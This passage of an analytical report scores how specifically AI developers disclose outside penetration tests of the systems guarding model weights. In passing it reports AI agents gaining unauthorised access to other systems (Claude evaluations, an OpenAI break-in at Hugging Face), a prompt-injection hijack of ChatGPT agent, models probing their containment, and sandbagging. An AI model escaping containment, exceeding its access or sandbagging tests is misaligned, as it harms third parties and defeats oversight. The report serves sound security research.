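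The audits score highest, with 4 points, partly because Anthropic reports a result from them. Outside auditors reviewed the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and made "important suggestions" for improving it, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this. The point for repairs is generous, because it rests on nearby sentences in which the company says that it has a process for fixing audit findings and takes up outside experts' recommendations.

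Readers are most likely to quote the last statement, in which Anthropic promises to "continue regularly engaging with world-class penetration testers and security red teamers" and explains that they probe its "infrastructure and product" for weaknesses that could endanger the weights. The statement is clearly about infrastructure, which makes it more useful than many of its kind. It still scores 3, the same as the invented sentence about "leading third-party experts", because Anthropic names no firm, gives no date, and doesn't say where the testers started or whether they got in.

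The grades for the three statements in the activation report can't be combined into a higher score, because the audits and penetration tests are different exercises. Anthropic's account of its public jailbreak challenge, published the same month, scores about 10.

In the activation report, Anthropic also said that the cloud partners hosting its models must have equivalent controls, including their own penetration tests, but it didn't say who sees the results. It said it intended to bring in outside experts more often for risk assessment, auditing and penetration testing. Nobody outside the company can check whether it has, because it didn't say how often it had used them before.

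### Arguments in place of lists

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force since February 24, 2026, is a complete rewrite. Anthropic now considers it "overly rigid" to list the controls that future models will need. It prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue about its risks and which attackers the argument must cover. Anthropic still uses the term ASL-3 for the protections on current models.

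The approach has an advantage, because a company can implement every control on a list and still leave one route to the weights unguarded, while an argument that theft is unlikely has to address that route. But such an argument needs evidence, and a serious attempt by outsiders to steal the weights is among the most direct evidence. Version 3.0 doesn't call for such an attempt, and it drops the earlier expectation of independent testing by renowned red-teamers. "Red-teaming" now refers to looking for jailbreaks and to checking the company's methods for auditing its models. For current models, the policy describes the protection of the weights as "a number of noteworthy security controls", which Anthropic promises to keep at least as robust as they are.

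The new policy lists more ambitious security measures in its column of recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could greatly speed up research in sensitive fields, it recommends protection roughly in line with RAND's SL4 and limits on what insiders, including the chief executive, can do. The blogger thezvi welcomes both points in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic describes what the industry should do more precisely than what it will do itself, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations on its own because the world might be less safe if a careful developer paused while others continued.

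The revisions that followed did not restore the tests, and Anthropic's summaries of them do not mention security testing. According to those summaries, version 3.1 of April 2026 clarifies a capability threshold and the company's freedom to pause development, version 3.2 gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say in outside reviews of risk reports, and version 3.3 of May revises the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

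### The weight-security appendices

Version 3.0 requires each risk report to describe the company's security measures and discuss how effective they are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, has an appendix of about two pages on model weight security. The appendix names the attackers in scope, repeats the six routes of attack and lists ten controls with a sentence or two on each. It mentions no penetration test, red-team exercise or outside tester.

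The appendix instead describes what each control is for. The limit on outgoing data, for example, makes copying terabytes of weights "more time-consuming and detectable". To measure this, a team could try to copy out a dummy file of the same size and report how much they had copied before anyone noticed. In May 2025 Anthropic called this control preliminary and expected the limits to eventually become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult. The February appendix doesn't say whether they have.

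Anthropic has also changed its explanation for leaving out the strongest attackers. The 2025 policy said these attackers would gain little from the model. In the February appendix, Anthropic acknowledges that defending against them would take security investments beyond what it has achieved so far. The newer wording is more informative but promises less. Version 2.2 required the company to show that it was highly protected, while in 2026 the safeguards "aim to be".

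In the public version, Anthropic marks a redaction in the entry on approval by a second person. It has also removed the whole preceding appendix, including its title, on grounds of public safety. Outsiders can't tell whether that appendix relates to tests.

The blog rud.is summarizes the corresponding appendix of the second risk report, published in August 2026. The ten controls are the same as in February, but six now have redacted caveats, whereas Anthropic had marked a redaction on only one before. Anthropic may have found more exceptions, or it may only be writing down ones it used to leave out. Sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of undisclosed flaws are still out of scope, and Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers. The blogger mentions no outside test of the ten controls, though his summary may have left one out. The outside attack he does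 describe is the METR staff member's attack on the monitoring of AI agents.

According to rud.is, the company also expects its systems to become harder to protect, because new computing capacity comes into use at providers whose security varies, models improve faster than defences, and model theft becomes more attractive as Anthropic closes off other ways of getting at its models' abilities. If this is right, test results quickly become outdated. A penetration test from early 2025 would provide little information about a network that has since spread to new providers, so the missing test dates matter more than they would for a company whose systems rarely change.

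According to thezvi, the August report describes the situation as of July 15, 2026, and the Trust had not used its power to ask for an outside review. Reports are due every three to six months, so the next should appear by mid-February 2027. News coverage that summer concentrated instead on incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's computers during evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) summarises these incidents, but they were attacks by the models, so readers can learn little from them about how well Anthropic guards the weights.

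System cards are a less promising place to look. In the February risk report, Anthropic explains that a system card mainly assesses what a model can do, while a risk report also covers security controls. Anthropic discussed weight security for Claude Opus 4.6 in a separate sabotage risk report, published on February 10, 2026. That report's appendix on the subject has the same two headings as the later one, "Overview" and "Notable security controls". For a significantly more capable model released between two risk reports, version 3.0 requires an update "in our System Card or elsewhere", but the update has to cover the model's capabilities and behaviour.

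### The roadmap's security goals

Anthropic's plans for better security are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the policy describes as public goals and "not hard commitments". As of October 19, 2026, the roadmap had one goal under security, "Leveling up across the board", with a target date of July 1, 2027. Anthropic aims to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements meant to harden its internal systems against attempts to get at its model weights and training. In October it added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platform to the list, because it is building its own data centres. The summary of the goal doesn't specify what counts as a strong majority, and it includes no commitment to have outsiders test the result.

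A second goal, due on January 1, 2027, concerns the insiders whom ASL-3 does not cover. Anthropic wants complete central records of its critical AI development work and plans to have AI search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. These records would help Anthropic catch a bribed researcher, or at least reconstruct what the researcher had done. An outside team could test the system by acting as a bribed researcher.

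The roadmap's most ambitious security projects were two "moonshots". The first was to build a prototype of how Anthropic's main work would run under extreme security, including on networks cut off from the outside world. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the deadline from May 15 to September 30 to free people for the broader goal, and it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built the prototype and planned to run models for users or staff in isolated environments in the near future. It reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal but had put physical security aside in favour of other work.

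This update also uses the word "test", but nobody was trying to break in. Anthropic ran its normal workloads in the prototype to find out how much the restrictions would reduce productivity. The results are useful to a company deciding whether to adopt the restrictions, though someone summarizing the update in a hurry could easily mistake this for a security test.

The second project produced a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which would reveal tampering. While building it, Anthropic began to sign all of its internal token traffic, so that any alteration would show. The signing has caught one fault, which the company describes as extremely rare and benign. This is a finding about Anthropic's own infrastructure, but it came from the company's own monitoring and concerns tampering with outputs, not theft of the weights.

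## What OpenAI says about tests of its own security

In *Security on the Path to AGI*, a post from March 26, 2025, OpenAI writes that it has partnered with SpecterOps, a security company that specialises in imitating attackers, to test its defences "through realistic simulated attacks across our infrastructure, including corporate, cloud and production environments". It calls the tests "continuous assessments". Anthropic's activation report, published two months later, mentions outside penetration testers but doesn't name any.

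### Scoring the SpecterOps statement

The word "infrastructure" settles what the testers attack, and "continuous" marks a standing practice. The table scores the statement on the seven items.

| Item | What OpenAI gives | Points |
|---|---|---|
| What was tested | Corporate, cloud and production environments | 1 |
| Who tested | SpecterOps | 2 |
| What access they started with | Nothing | 0 |
| What attacker they imitated | "Sophisticated threats" | 1 |
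| When and how often | "Continuous" | 1 |
| What they found | Nothing | 0 |
| What the developer did about it | Nothing | 0 |
| Total | | 5 |

The list of three environments narrows "our infrastructure" very little. The corporate environment includes every employee's laptop and account, the cloud environment includes whatever OpenAI runs on rented computers, and the production systems serve OpenAI's customers. Together, they cover most of what a company of this kind operates. A lenient reader could still give 2 points for the target, since SpecterOps would know if it had never attacked the production systems.

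The post doesn't mention model weights. The servers that answer ChatGPT users need a copy of the weights, so a team attacking production may have come close to them, but its rules may equally have put those servers off limits. The list also leaves out the research clusters where OpenAI trains unreleased models, though the word "including" means the list may be incomplete.

OpenAI writes that the assessments "enable us to identify vulnerabilities proactively". This is the purpose of any such test, and it doesn't show whether SpecterOps found any vulnerabilities or how serious they were. "Continuous" could describe a permanent team or a contract for two exercises a year. The post gives no start date and no date for the latest exercise, so a reader in late 2026 can't tell from it whether the tests are still going on.

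### What SpecterOps confirms

In a post of April 22, 2026, SpecterOps's chief technology officer, Jared Atkinson, explained why OpenAI had picked the firm for Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted defenders access to models with advanced hacking abilities. One reason he gave was years of experience "with red teams and defenders" at large companies and government agencies, "including OpenAI itself" (SpecterOps, 2026).

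This confirms that the two companies have worked together. It doesn't confirm that SpecterOps attacked the three environments on OpenAI's list, and it gives no dates or findings. The wording would also fit if SpecterOps had only trained OpenAI's red team or helped with its exercises. In its own post, OpenAI mentions that the two companies also produce training material to improve the security skills of OpenAI's models. Atkinson could have meant the testing, the training material, or both.

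The business ties between SpecterOps and OpenAI have grown since. SpecterOps was in the first group for Trusted Access, along with Nvidia, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. It uses the models to improve BloodHound, its software for finding chains of permissions that an intruder could follow to important systems. Frank (2026) writes in *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI’s Call for Collective Cyber Defense* that the firm has signed an open letter from OpenAI and takes part in its Daybreak partner programme. In August 2026, SpecterOps hosted a panel at the Black Hat security conference with one speaker from each of the two companies. According to the transcript in CyberWire's *Frontier models and the future of cyber defense* (2026), neither speaker described SpecterOps testing OpenAI.

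None of this suggests that SpecterOps goes easy on OpenAI, since every paid tester depends on its client's money and a firm that misses obvious holes loses its reputation. But a partner with early access to OpenAI's models has little to gain from publishing unflattering details, so its silence doesn't show whether it found problems. Robby Winchester, the SpecterOps speaker on the panel, said that a penetration test consists of acts that would be crimes if the client had not agreed to them under specific circumstances. If SpecterOps attacked OpenAI, there should therefore be an agreement about what it was allowed to do. That agreement would be better evidence, and a regulator or auditor could ask to see it.

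### What the frameworks require

METR's comparison of safety frameworks gives only the headings for much of OpenAI's security list. The full text is in an appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025). The appendix lists the practices that OpenAI will require for models of "High" capability, the lower of its two thresholds. A model crosses that threshold when it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

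One required practice is red-teaming of "corporate, research, and product systems". This adds the research systems missing from the SpecterOps statement, but OpenAI doesn't say who should attack them, so its own staff could meet the requirement alone. OpenAI also requires regular "internal and external assessments" to check that the controls work, with reports to its leadership, and third-party audits of both compliance with standards and "robustness against identified threats". The auditors may need to attack something, because robustness is hard to judge from paperwork, but OpenAI doesn't commit them to doing so.

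The most valuable line for an outsider is OpenAI's commitment to periodically share findings, repairs and key measurements from its internal and independent audits within the company, and to summarise them publicly. Findings and repairs are among the items on which the SpecterOps statement scores 0. The commitment covers audits, so OpenAI could argue that it excludes red-team results. Even so, a reader can fairly ask the company where the audit summaries are. Its August and September 2026 posts on Astra, then its most capable model, discuss security at length but include no such summaries.

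It is unclear how far the list binds OpenAI. It opens with "We will require", but the appendix is titled "Illustrative safeguards", and OpenAI warns readers in the introduction not to treat the contents as definitive. If a practice were missing, it would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken a promise. OpenAI also doesn't specify which attackers the controls should stop, beyond "external and internal adversaries", whereas Anthropic at least names the ones it excludes.

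The evidence that the controls work goes to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body appointed by the company's leadership. Before a launch covered by the framework, the group gets a report that matches each route to severe harm with safeguards and security controls and describes how well the safeguards work. The framework doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing that report. It does provide for outsiders to stress-test safeguards if OpenAI thinks a launch warrants it and good testers are available, but that provision is about models, not the security of OpenAI's own systems.

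On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework counts model weights among the company's "critical assets" and lists red teaming and penetration testing among the "internal and external assessments" that validate OpenAI's security controls. This ties attack tests to the weights more closely than the SpecterOps post does. But the list also includes audits and certification, which outsiders carry out by definition, so the sentence would still be true if OpenAI did all the red teaming and penetration testing itself. The framework names no tester, which makes it less specific than the previous year's blog post.

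### What to expect from the system cards

A reader looking for an outside test might start with OpenAI's recent system cards, from ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that operates a computer for its user, to GPT-6 Astra. The Preparedness Framework doesn't require a card to report tests of infrastructure. For a major launch, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations, its reasons for releasing the model and, for models above the High threshold, information about safeguards. Safeguards can include security controls, so a card may describe how OpenAI guards the weights. A reader can check whether the card also reports an attack on those controls and names a tester or gives a result.

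The test results that OpenAI refers readers to in the cards are mostly from tests of models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) points to the cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 for more on stress-testing the safeguards against biological misuse, which took more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns. For Astra, OpenAI promised a card with more detail on "safety, security and alignment testing". "Security" could refer to infrastructure, but the surrounding text is about hackers misusing the model and the model exceeding its instructions, so it is unclear whether the promise covers infrastructure tests.

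The 2025 post also gives precise details of an outside security test. In July 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, attacked ChatGPT agent after getting early access to study its design. It found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. The team first thought attackers could not use them, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents through planted instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

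This account scores 13 out of 14, losing a point because it describes the attacker only as "sophisticated". But the target in this test was a customer's session, so CAISI's success doesn't show whether an intruder could reach the weights. A company can usually fix a product flaw for all its users at once, so publishing the flaw is safer than publishing the layout of an internal network. Publishing the date of an infrastructure test doesn't carry the risk that publishing the network's layout does.

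### The security requirements that stopped work on Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the higher threshold. In hacking, a model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, including isolated test environments and "enhanced model weight protections and encryption".

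Eleven days later, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI had since paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. During the pause, it "further hardened and red-teamed" its research environments. Many workloads stayed on hold until staff could move them into environments that met the new requirements. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, it restarted its large frontier training run on August 28, once the requirements were in place, and was still holding back some smaller experiments.

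These pauses are better evidence than a promise, because OpenAI gave up weeks of training on its main product and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A company that wrote security rules for show would have little reason to halt its own research over them. The pauses don't show that the requirements were sufficient, because OpenAI wrote them and decided which workloads met them.

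None of the three posts reports an external test of infrastructure. The closest is the August red-teaming of the research environments, but OpenAI doesn't say who did it or what they found. It lists changes made in the same period, such as removing shared services that might be vulnerable, but doesn't say whether a test prompted any of them.

A reader could mistake several phrases in the posts for descriptions of outside tests of OpenAI's own security. The "external red-teaming" in *Path to Astra* is a search for ways to make Astra help hackers. The August 7 post mentions "security controls" and "third-party testing partners" in one sentence, but there OpenAI is recommending controls to the outsiders who test its models, for their own security. On September 1, OpenAI reported that "retrospective testing" led it to believe its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident,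 but it named no outside party in that test.

In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the rewriting was still under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and cited the framework without mentioning a new version. Version 2 lists security practices only for High models, so readers had no comparable list for Astra, only the summaries in the posts.

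### OpenAI's models as testers

Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI's leaders have said more about testing by its own models than about testing by outside firms. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, writes in *The Defender's Window* that the company uses its models to "continuously enumerate, probe, and identify potential attack paths" in its products, infrastructure and systems. He reports no findings for the company, but says ChatGPT found 13 issues in his personal website in about 15 minutes and then fixed them in an hour.

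Clint Gibler, who leads OpenAI's work on cybersecurity, said on the Black Hat panel with SpecterOps that OpenAI's internal red team already places AI agents at different points in the company's environment and tells each one to get round a particular control. The agents keep trying to break properties that the designers assume always hold. One example is that nobody in one part of the network can reach a certain database.

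OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) gives the most detail. OpenAI now aims to train its frontier models without live internet access, inside sandboxes (enclosures that restrict what a program can do), virtual machines and a network perimeter that cuts off the whole cluster. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, cross a security boundary or contact agents they should be isolated from.

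All of this is internal testing, even though a model does the attacking. OpenAI chooses the targets, trains the attacker, sees the results and decides what to publish, and no outsider can contradict its account. Internal testing still has advantages. Agents can check thousands of boundaries every day, while a hired team works for a few weeks, and a test that starts inside the network can find holes that an outside attacker would never reach.

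Its main weakness is that OpenAI's staff choose the assumptions to test, so a wrong assumption that nobody has written down may go untested. Agents on a network also don't test whether an attacker could bribe employees or walk into a data centre. Testing is harder still when the models under test are themselves the threat. The Preparedness Framework lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a test than under real conditions, as a risk that needs research. An escape proves that a sandbox has a hole, but a failure to escape is weaker evidence that the sandbox is secure, because the model may not have tried as hard as it could.

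### New outside firms in November 2026

In November, OpenAI announced work with two more outside firms. On November 2, it wrote that researchers from Cathedral, a security company, would join its own teams in using its models "to challenge our defenses" in its next "internal security sprint", which makes the sprint partly external. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* reports that OpenAI had earlier asked a quarter of its developers to set aside time to find and fix weaknesses.

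The other firm is Hacktron. Its chief executive, Zhang, writes in a short announcement, *Partnering with OpenAI*, that its researchers will concentrate on the connections between OpenAI's systems and other companies' services, after earlier work in OpenAI's bug bounty. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) dates OpenAI's announcement to November 6. These connections matter for the weights because a compromised supplier is one of the routes on RAND's list, but neither company mentions the weights as a target.

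OpenAI has also raised the rewards in its bounty, which covers its infrastructure as well as its products. The maximum rose from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, and *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports a new top reward of nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws. Higher rewards should attract more skilled hunters, but they are not test results. Under a separate agreement, four organisations will get inside access to OpenAI. The tasks listed in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concern aligning models and monitoring their behaviour, and none is a break-in test of the company's infrastructure.

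The table scores OpenAI's other statements about testing its infrastructure on the same seven items.

| Statement | Kind | Target | Tester | Access | Attacker | Timing | Findings | Repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework: red-teaming exercises | Requirement | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Preparedness Framework: third-party audits | Requirement | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
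| Frontier Governance Framework: internal and external assessments | Standing practice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| August 2026: red-teaming of research environments | Past test | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| November 2026: sprint with Cathedral | Plan | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| November 2026: work with Hacktron | Plan | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| November 2026: own models attack the research containment | Standing practice | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

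The point for repairs in August is generous, for the reason given above. The account of the containment tests scores highest because OpenAI names the barriers, describes what the attacking models try to do and implies that they start inside. These tests concern a model getting out, which is a different danger from theft. The two overlap in one way, since it is also harder to copy terabytes of weights from a cluster with no route to the internet. But if the attacking models found no way out, that would be little evidence that the weights are safe from a bribed engineer with a valid account, or that the copies on the servers that answer customers are secure.

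## What Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI say

Anthropic and OpenAI mainly build AI models, so when either describes tests of "our infrastructure", the tests probably involve the systems that hold the model weights. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also sell cloud computing to businesses, and they constantly test their networks for reasons unrelated to AI. When one of them mentions penetration tests, the reader has to find out whether those tests involved its AI models at all.

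### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026) includes one statement about current tests. DeepMind writes that "security infrastructure at Google is subject to penetration testing" and other assessments, and that Google continually improves the infrastructure in response. The statement scores 2 points, 1 for the target and 1 for repairs. DeepMind doesn't say who does the testing, so Google's own staff may do all of it.

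DeepMind fairly clearly regards these tests as evidence about the security of its model weights. It mentions them in a passage on how it judges whether its security measures work, and its own example of such a measure is preventing theft of the weights. It also writes that it protects its models with "Google's common security infrastructure", a phrase it links to Google Cloud's documentation. DeepMind is therefore relying on Google's general security programme and on the tests of that programme.

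However, the statement would be true even if no tester had ever tried to reach the weights of Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models. Google could test its login systems, its office network and the separation between its cloud customers every month and find nothing, even if a researcher had left a copy of the weights in an internal folder that thousands of colleagues can open. Testers would find that copy only if their assignment included the research group's own storage and they started with an ordinary employee's account. DeepMind doesn't say whether its tests met either condition. This missing information also matters for Anthropic, which relies partly on its cloud partners' own penetration tests.

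The April version introduced "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. DeepMind's second statement is that the extra measures "may include", among other things, "advanced red-teaming that simulates well-resourced adversaries". Its example of such adversaries is advanced persistent threat groups, skilled intruders who stay inside a network for months and often work for states. This statement also scores 2, with 1 point each for the target and the attacker. The word "may" means DeepMind could reach the level without any red-team exercise. If it did run one, the team might imitate stronger attackers than the level is meant to stop, in which case a successful break-in would not show that DeepMind had missed its own target.

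DeepMind also explains in a footnote that it has adopted the goals of RAND's levels but not the specific measures RAND lists for each, such as the outside penetration test at SL2 and the elite outside red team at SL3. DeepMind recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development, but this doesn't mean an outside team will attack the systems that hold such a model.

DeepMind also does not have to reach the recommended security level before it releases a model. It may instead accept the risk if it judges the security adequate, for example because it matches that of other models with similar capabilities, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. A newsletter commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new security level but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little accountability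 to outsiders. The framework's wording on tests supports that objection, since DeepMind does not commit to using an outside tester or to stopping a release because of any particular test result.

Google DeepMind publishes evaluation results and mitigation plans in safety reports on individual models, which it summarises in model cards. Security test results could appear there too. In the framework, "mitigations" covers both security and safeguards against misuse, so readers should check which kind a safety report tested.

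### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft has made the most relevant promise of the three cloud companies. The edition of its framework that METR excerpted in December 2025 includes red-teaming that simulates attackers trying to steal the weights, with third parties taking part "where appropriate". This earns 3 points, one each for the target, the tester and the attacker. The promise ties the attack to the weights, which DeepMind does only indirectly. But Microsoft doesn't say when third parties would be appropriate.

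Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated February 2026, is a newer edition, so anyone quoting the promise should check that it still appears there. OpenAI published a document with the same title in May, so it is easy to attribute a quotation to the wrong company. Microsoft writes that its framework rests on "full-stack security" with comprehensive protections for "key assets". "Full-stack" suggests a company-wide programme that protects everything from hardware to applications. The phrase describes protection, not testing, so it scores 0. Microsoft also leaves its less capable models to a broader governance programme, so a promise in the framework may not apply to most of the models it runs.

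The measures Amazon lists in METR's excerpts are controls, and a developer can have all of them without anyone having tried to get past them. The excerpts are too short to score Amazon's whole framework. A reader who needs a score can search the full text for "penetration", "red team", "independent" and "third party", and ask the same question about any match as for Google. Amazon's cloud division has its own security pages for customers, but a test described there may cover the cloud platform and not Amazon's own models.

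Amazon or Microsoft could settle the question with one sentence stating that its yearly outside test covers the storage and servers that hold its own most capable models. This would not help an attacker, since anyone who wants the weights already knows they are on some server.

### Meta

METR's excerpts from Meta's framework contain too little about testing to score it. A Future of Life Institute review, discussed below, credits Meta with bug bounties that cover "catastrophic risk factors". Bounties invite outsiders to look for flaws, but "catastrophic risk" usually refers to what a model might help someone do rather than the security of the system itself. Without the programme's rules, the statement is best marked "unclear".

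Meta has published the weights of many of its models, and Google, Microsoft and xAI have done the same for some of theirs. If any of these companies reports a test of its weight storage, it therefore needs to name the models or at least say they are unreleased.

### xAI

The developer of the Grok models has used three names in a year, so readers have to search for all of them. In August 2026 its legal name was xAI LLC, and it did business as SpaceXAI. In *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, Chu (2026) reports that Musk announced a change to SpaceXSI in October, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence".

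Of the five companies, xAI, now called SpaceXSI, makes the clearest statement about an outside test. On its *Trust & Security* page, it writes that it engages third-party specialists for "external penetration testing of the production application at least annually". The wording was still there on November 17, 2026. The statement gets 1 point each for the target, the tester and the frequency. A further point for access is debatable. In penetration testing, an "external" test starts outside the company's network, and the word would otherwise be redundant because the sentence already mentions third parties. With that point, the total is 4, one more than Anthropic's statement about its regular penetration testers.

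But xAI's test is probably further from the model weights than the one Anthropic describes. The "production application" is the service customers use. The rest of the page is mostly about customers' data, including backups, audit logs and privacy law, and doesn't mention model weights. A tester could find a serious flaw, such as one customer being able to read another's conversations, without getting any closer to the weights. The bug bounty on the same page supports "continuous assessment of product security". xAI sends reports of jailbreaks to a different address, so the bounty is for security flaws, not flaws in the model's behaviour.

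xAI (2026) covers the weights in a different document, the framework in force since June 30. It describes encrypting the weights, limiting access by employee role, and monitoring for unauthorised transfers. xAI bases its security on NIST 800-171, a US government standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified information, and has SOC 2 Type II audits. The framework mentions no penetration test. Its several references to "red-teaming" concern the model's abilities, AI agents in sandboxes and ways of spotting incidents. Nothing links the yearly test of the application to the controls on the weights, so the two documents can't be combined into one stronger statement.

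The framework also replaced a claim that a test could have refuted. In the version of December 30, xAI (2025) wrote that its security was sufficient to stop theft by a "motivated non-state actor". A red team imitating a criminal gang could have disproved this by copying the weights. xAI now promises to keep a documented "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers its measures are designed to stop, including state-sponsored ones and insiders. These include more dangerous attackers than Anthropic's standard covers. However, xAI promises only to write the goal down and review it every year, and doesn't claim to have reached it.

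The June text also omits a passage in which xAI said it might give unredacted versions of its publications to "vetted and qualified external red teams". Reading these could have helped outsiders judge the rest of what xAI publishes, though it would not have let them attack xAI's systems.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) has twelve sections, none of them on the company's own security. The benchmarks in its section on "cyber capabilities and safeguards" measure how well the model hacks or reviews code. The card credits about a dozen outside organisations, including Mercor, Databricks and Vals AI, with running particular capability benchmarks, and it gives their results to a decimal place. The company is therefore willing to name outside testers, but its security page names none and gives no results.

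Two other sources add little about xAI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI*, part of a public registry of cloud providers' security documents, contains only a questionnaire about Grok, listed since January 2026. It has yes-or-no questions about controls, with space for explanations. xAI's security FAQ refers customers who have signed a non-disclosure agreement to a trust centre for the company's certifications, and a customer could ask there for a summary of the latest penetration test.

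xAI is also worried about a way of stealing a model's abilities that doesn't involve the weights. In *distillation*, someone collects a large number of a model's answers and trains another model on them. xAI says it has security measures against this. A penetration test of the weight store wouldn't check them, since the thief only needs to be a customer.

### Smaller and non-US developers

Few of the smaller developers publish enough to score any points. Canada's Cohere gets 1 point for the target because it lists penetration tests and bug bounties. NVIDIA's promises are about controls, and G42's yearly external review covers its framework, so it would not involve attacking a network. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no published safety framework when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence in the spring of 2026, and the institute urged France's Mistral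 to publish a full one. A company without a framework may still describe penetration tests on a page for customers, as xAI does, so that is the next place to look. DeepSeek and Mistral, like Meta, have released the weights of many of their models.

### Whether a failed attack proves anything

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they published a score, the quotations behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. The totals ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice from any of the twelve on each criterion would score 54 per cent.

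The researchers use "containment measures" for security against theft of the weights or against a model copying itself to outside systems. These measures fall under risk treatment, where the median score was 21 per cent and a framework combining the best practices would score 54 per cent. The researchers conclude that mechanisms for independent oversight are "largely absent" across the frameworks. They also criticise phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which don't let outsiders tell what the company will do. DeepMind's "may include" and Microsoft's "where appropriate" have the same problem.

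They also score written commitments, which may differ from what a company does. Anthropic, DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have all issued new versions of their frameworks since, and Anthropic earned its 34 per cent with an earlier policy that still called for independent testing by expert red-teamers. According to the study, companies have weakened some commitments without a clear justification, and outsiders can't easily tell this from reasonable adaptation without a log of changes. xAI's June framework has no such log, so readers can find out that the sentence about non-state attackers was removed only by comparing the two versions.

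The study's scheme requires strong evidence about containment. A developer should define in advance how effective a measure has to be and justify that threshold with a model of the risk. Under this scheme, red-teaming provides evidence about a measure but doesn't prove that it is sufficient, because the team may have missed a way to defeat it. Without a threshold, nobody can say how much effort defeating the measure should have taken.

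This is logically correct, but it matters less than it seems to, because no method proves that a network is secure. Audits and carefully written arguments can miss holes too. How much a failed attack should change a reader's mind depends on how likely the team was to find a hole if there was one.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer's defences have a hole a criminal gang could find in three months. An outside team then attacks and fails. If such a team would find an existing hole 70 per cent of the time, the chance that there is one falls to 0.15 / 0.65, or about 23 per cent. If the team had only a few days and no inside access, and would find a hole 20 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to 0.4 / 0.9, or about 44 per cent. If two independent teams of the stronger kind both fail, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. The second team has to be independent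 because a firm that repeats its own methods will tend to miss the same hole again.

These numbers are invented, but they show which details a reader needs. Whether 70 or 20 per cent is closer to the truth depends on the testers' starting access, the attacker they imitated and the time they had. Developers mostly leave these details out, which is the main reason "We commissioned a red team and it failed" is weak evidence.

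The study's objection also does not apply when a red team succeeds, because one copied file shows that the defences can fail against that kind of attacker. A developer that publishes its threshold before the test, as xAI in effect did in December 2025, gives outsiders a claim that a single result can disprove.

Testing and arithmetic together can come close to showing that some security measures are sufficient. One example is a limit on outgoing data, which Anthropic uses. If a model's weights take up 5 terabytes and the limit is 100 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 50 days to copy them out, and staff who check outgoing traffic every week have seven chances to notice. This depends on whether the limit holds on every route out and whether staff notice, and a red team can test both with a dummy file.

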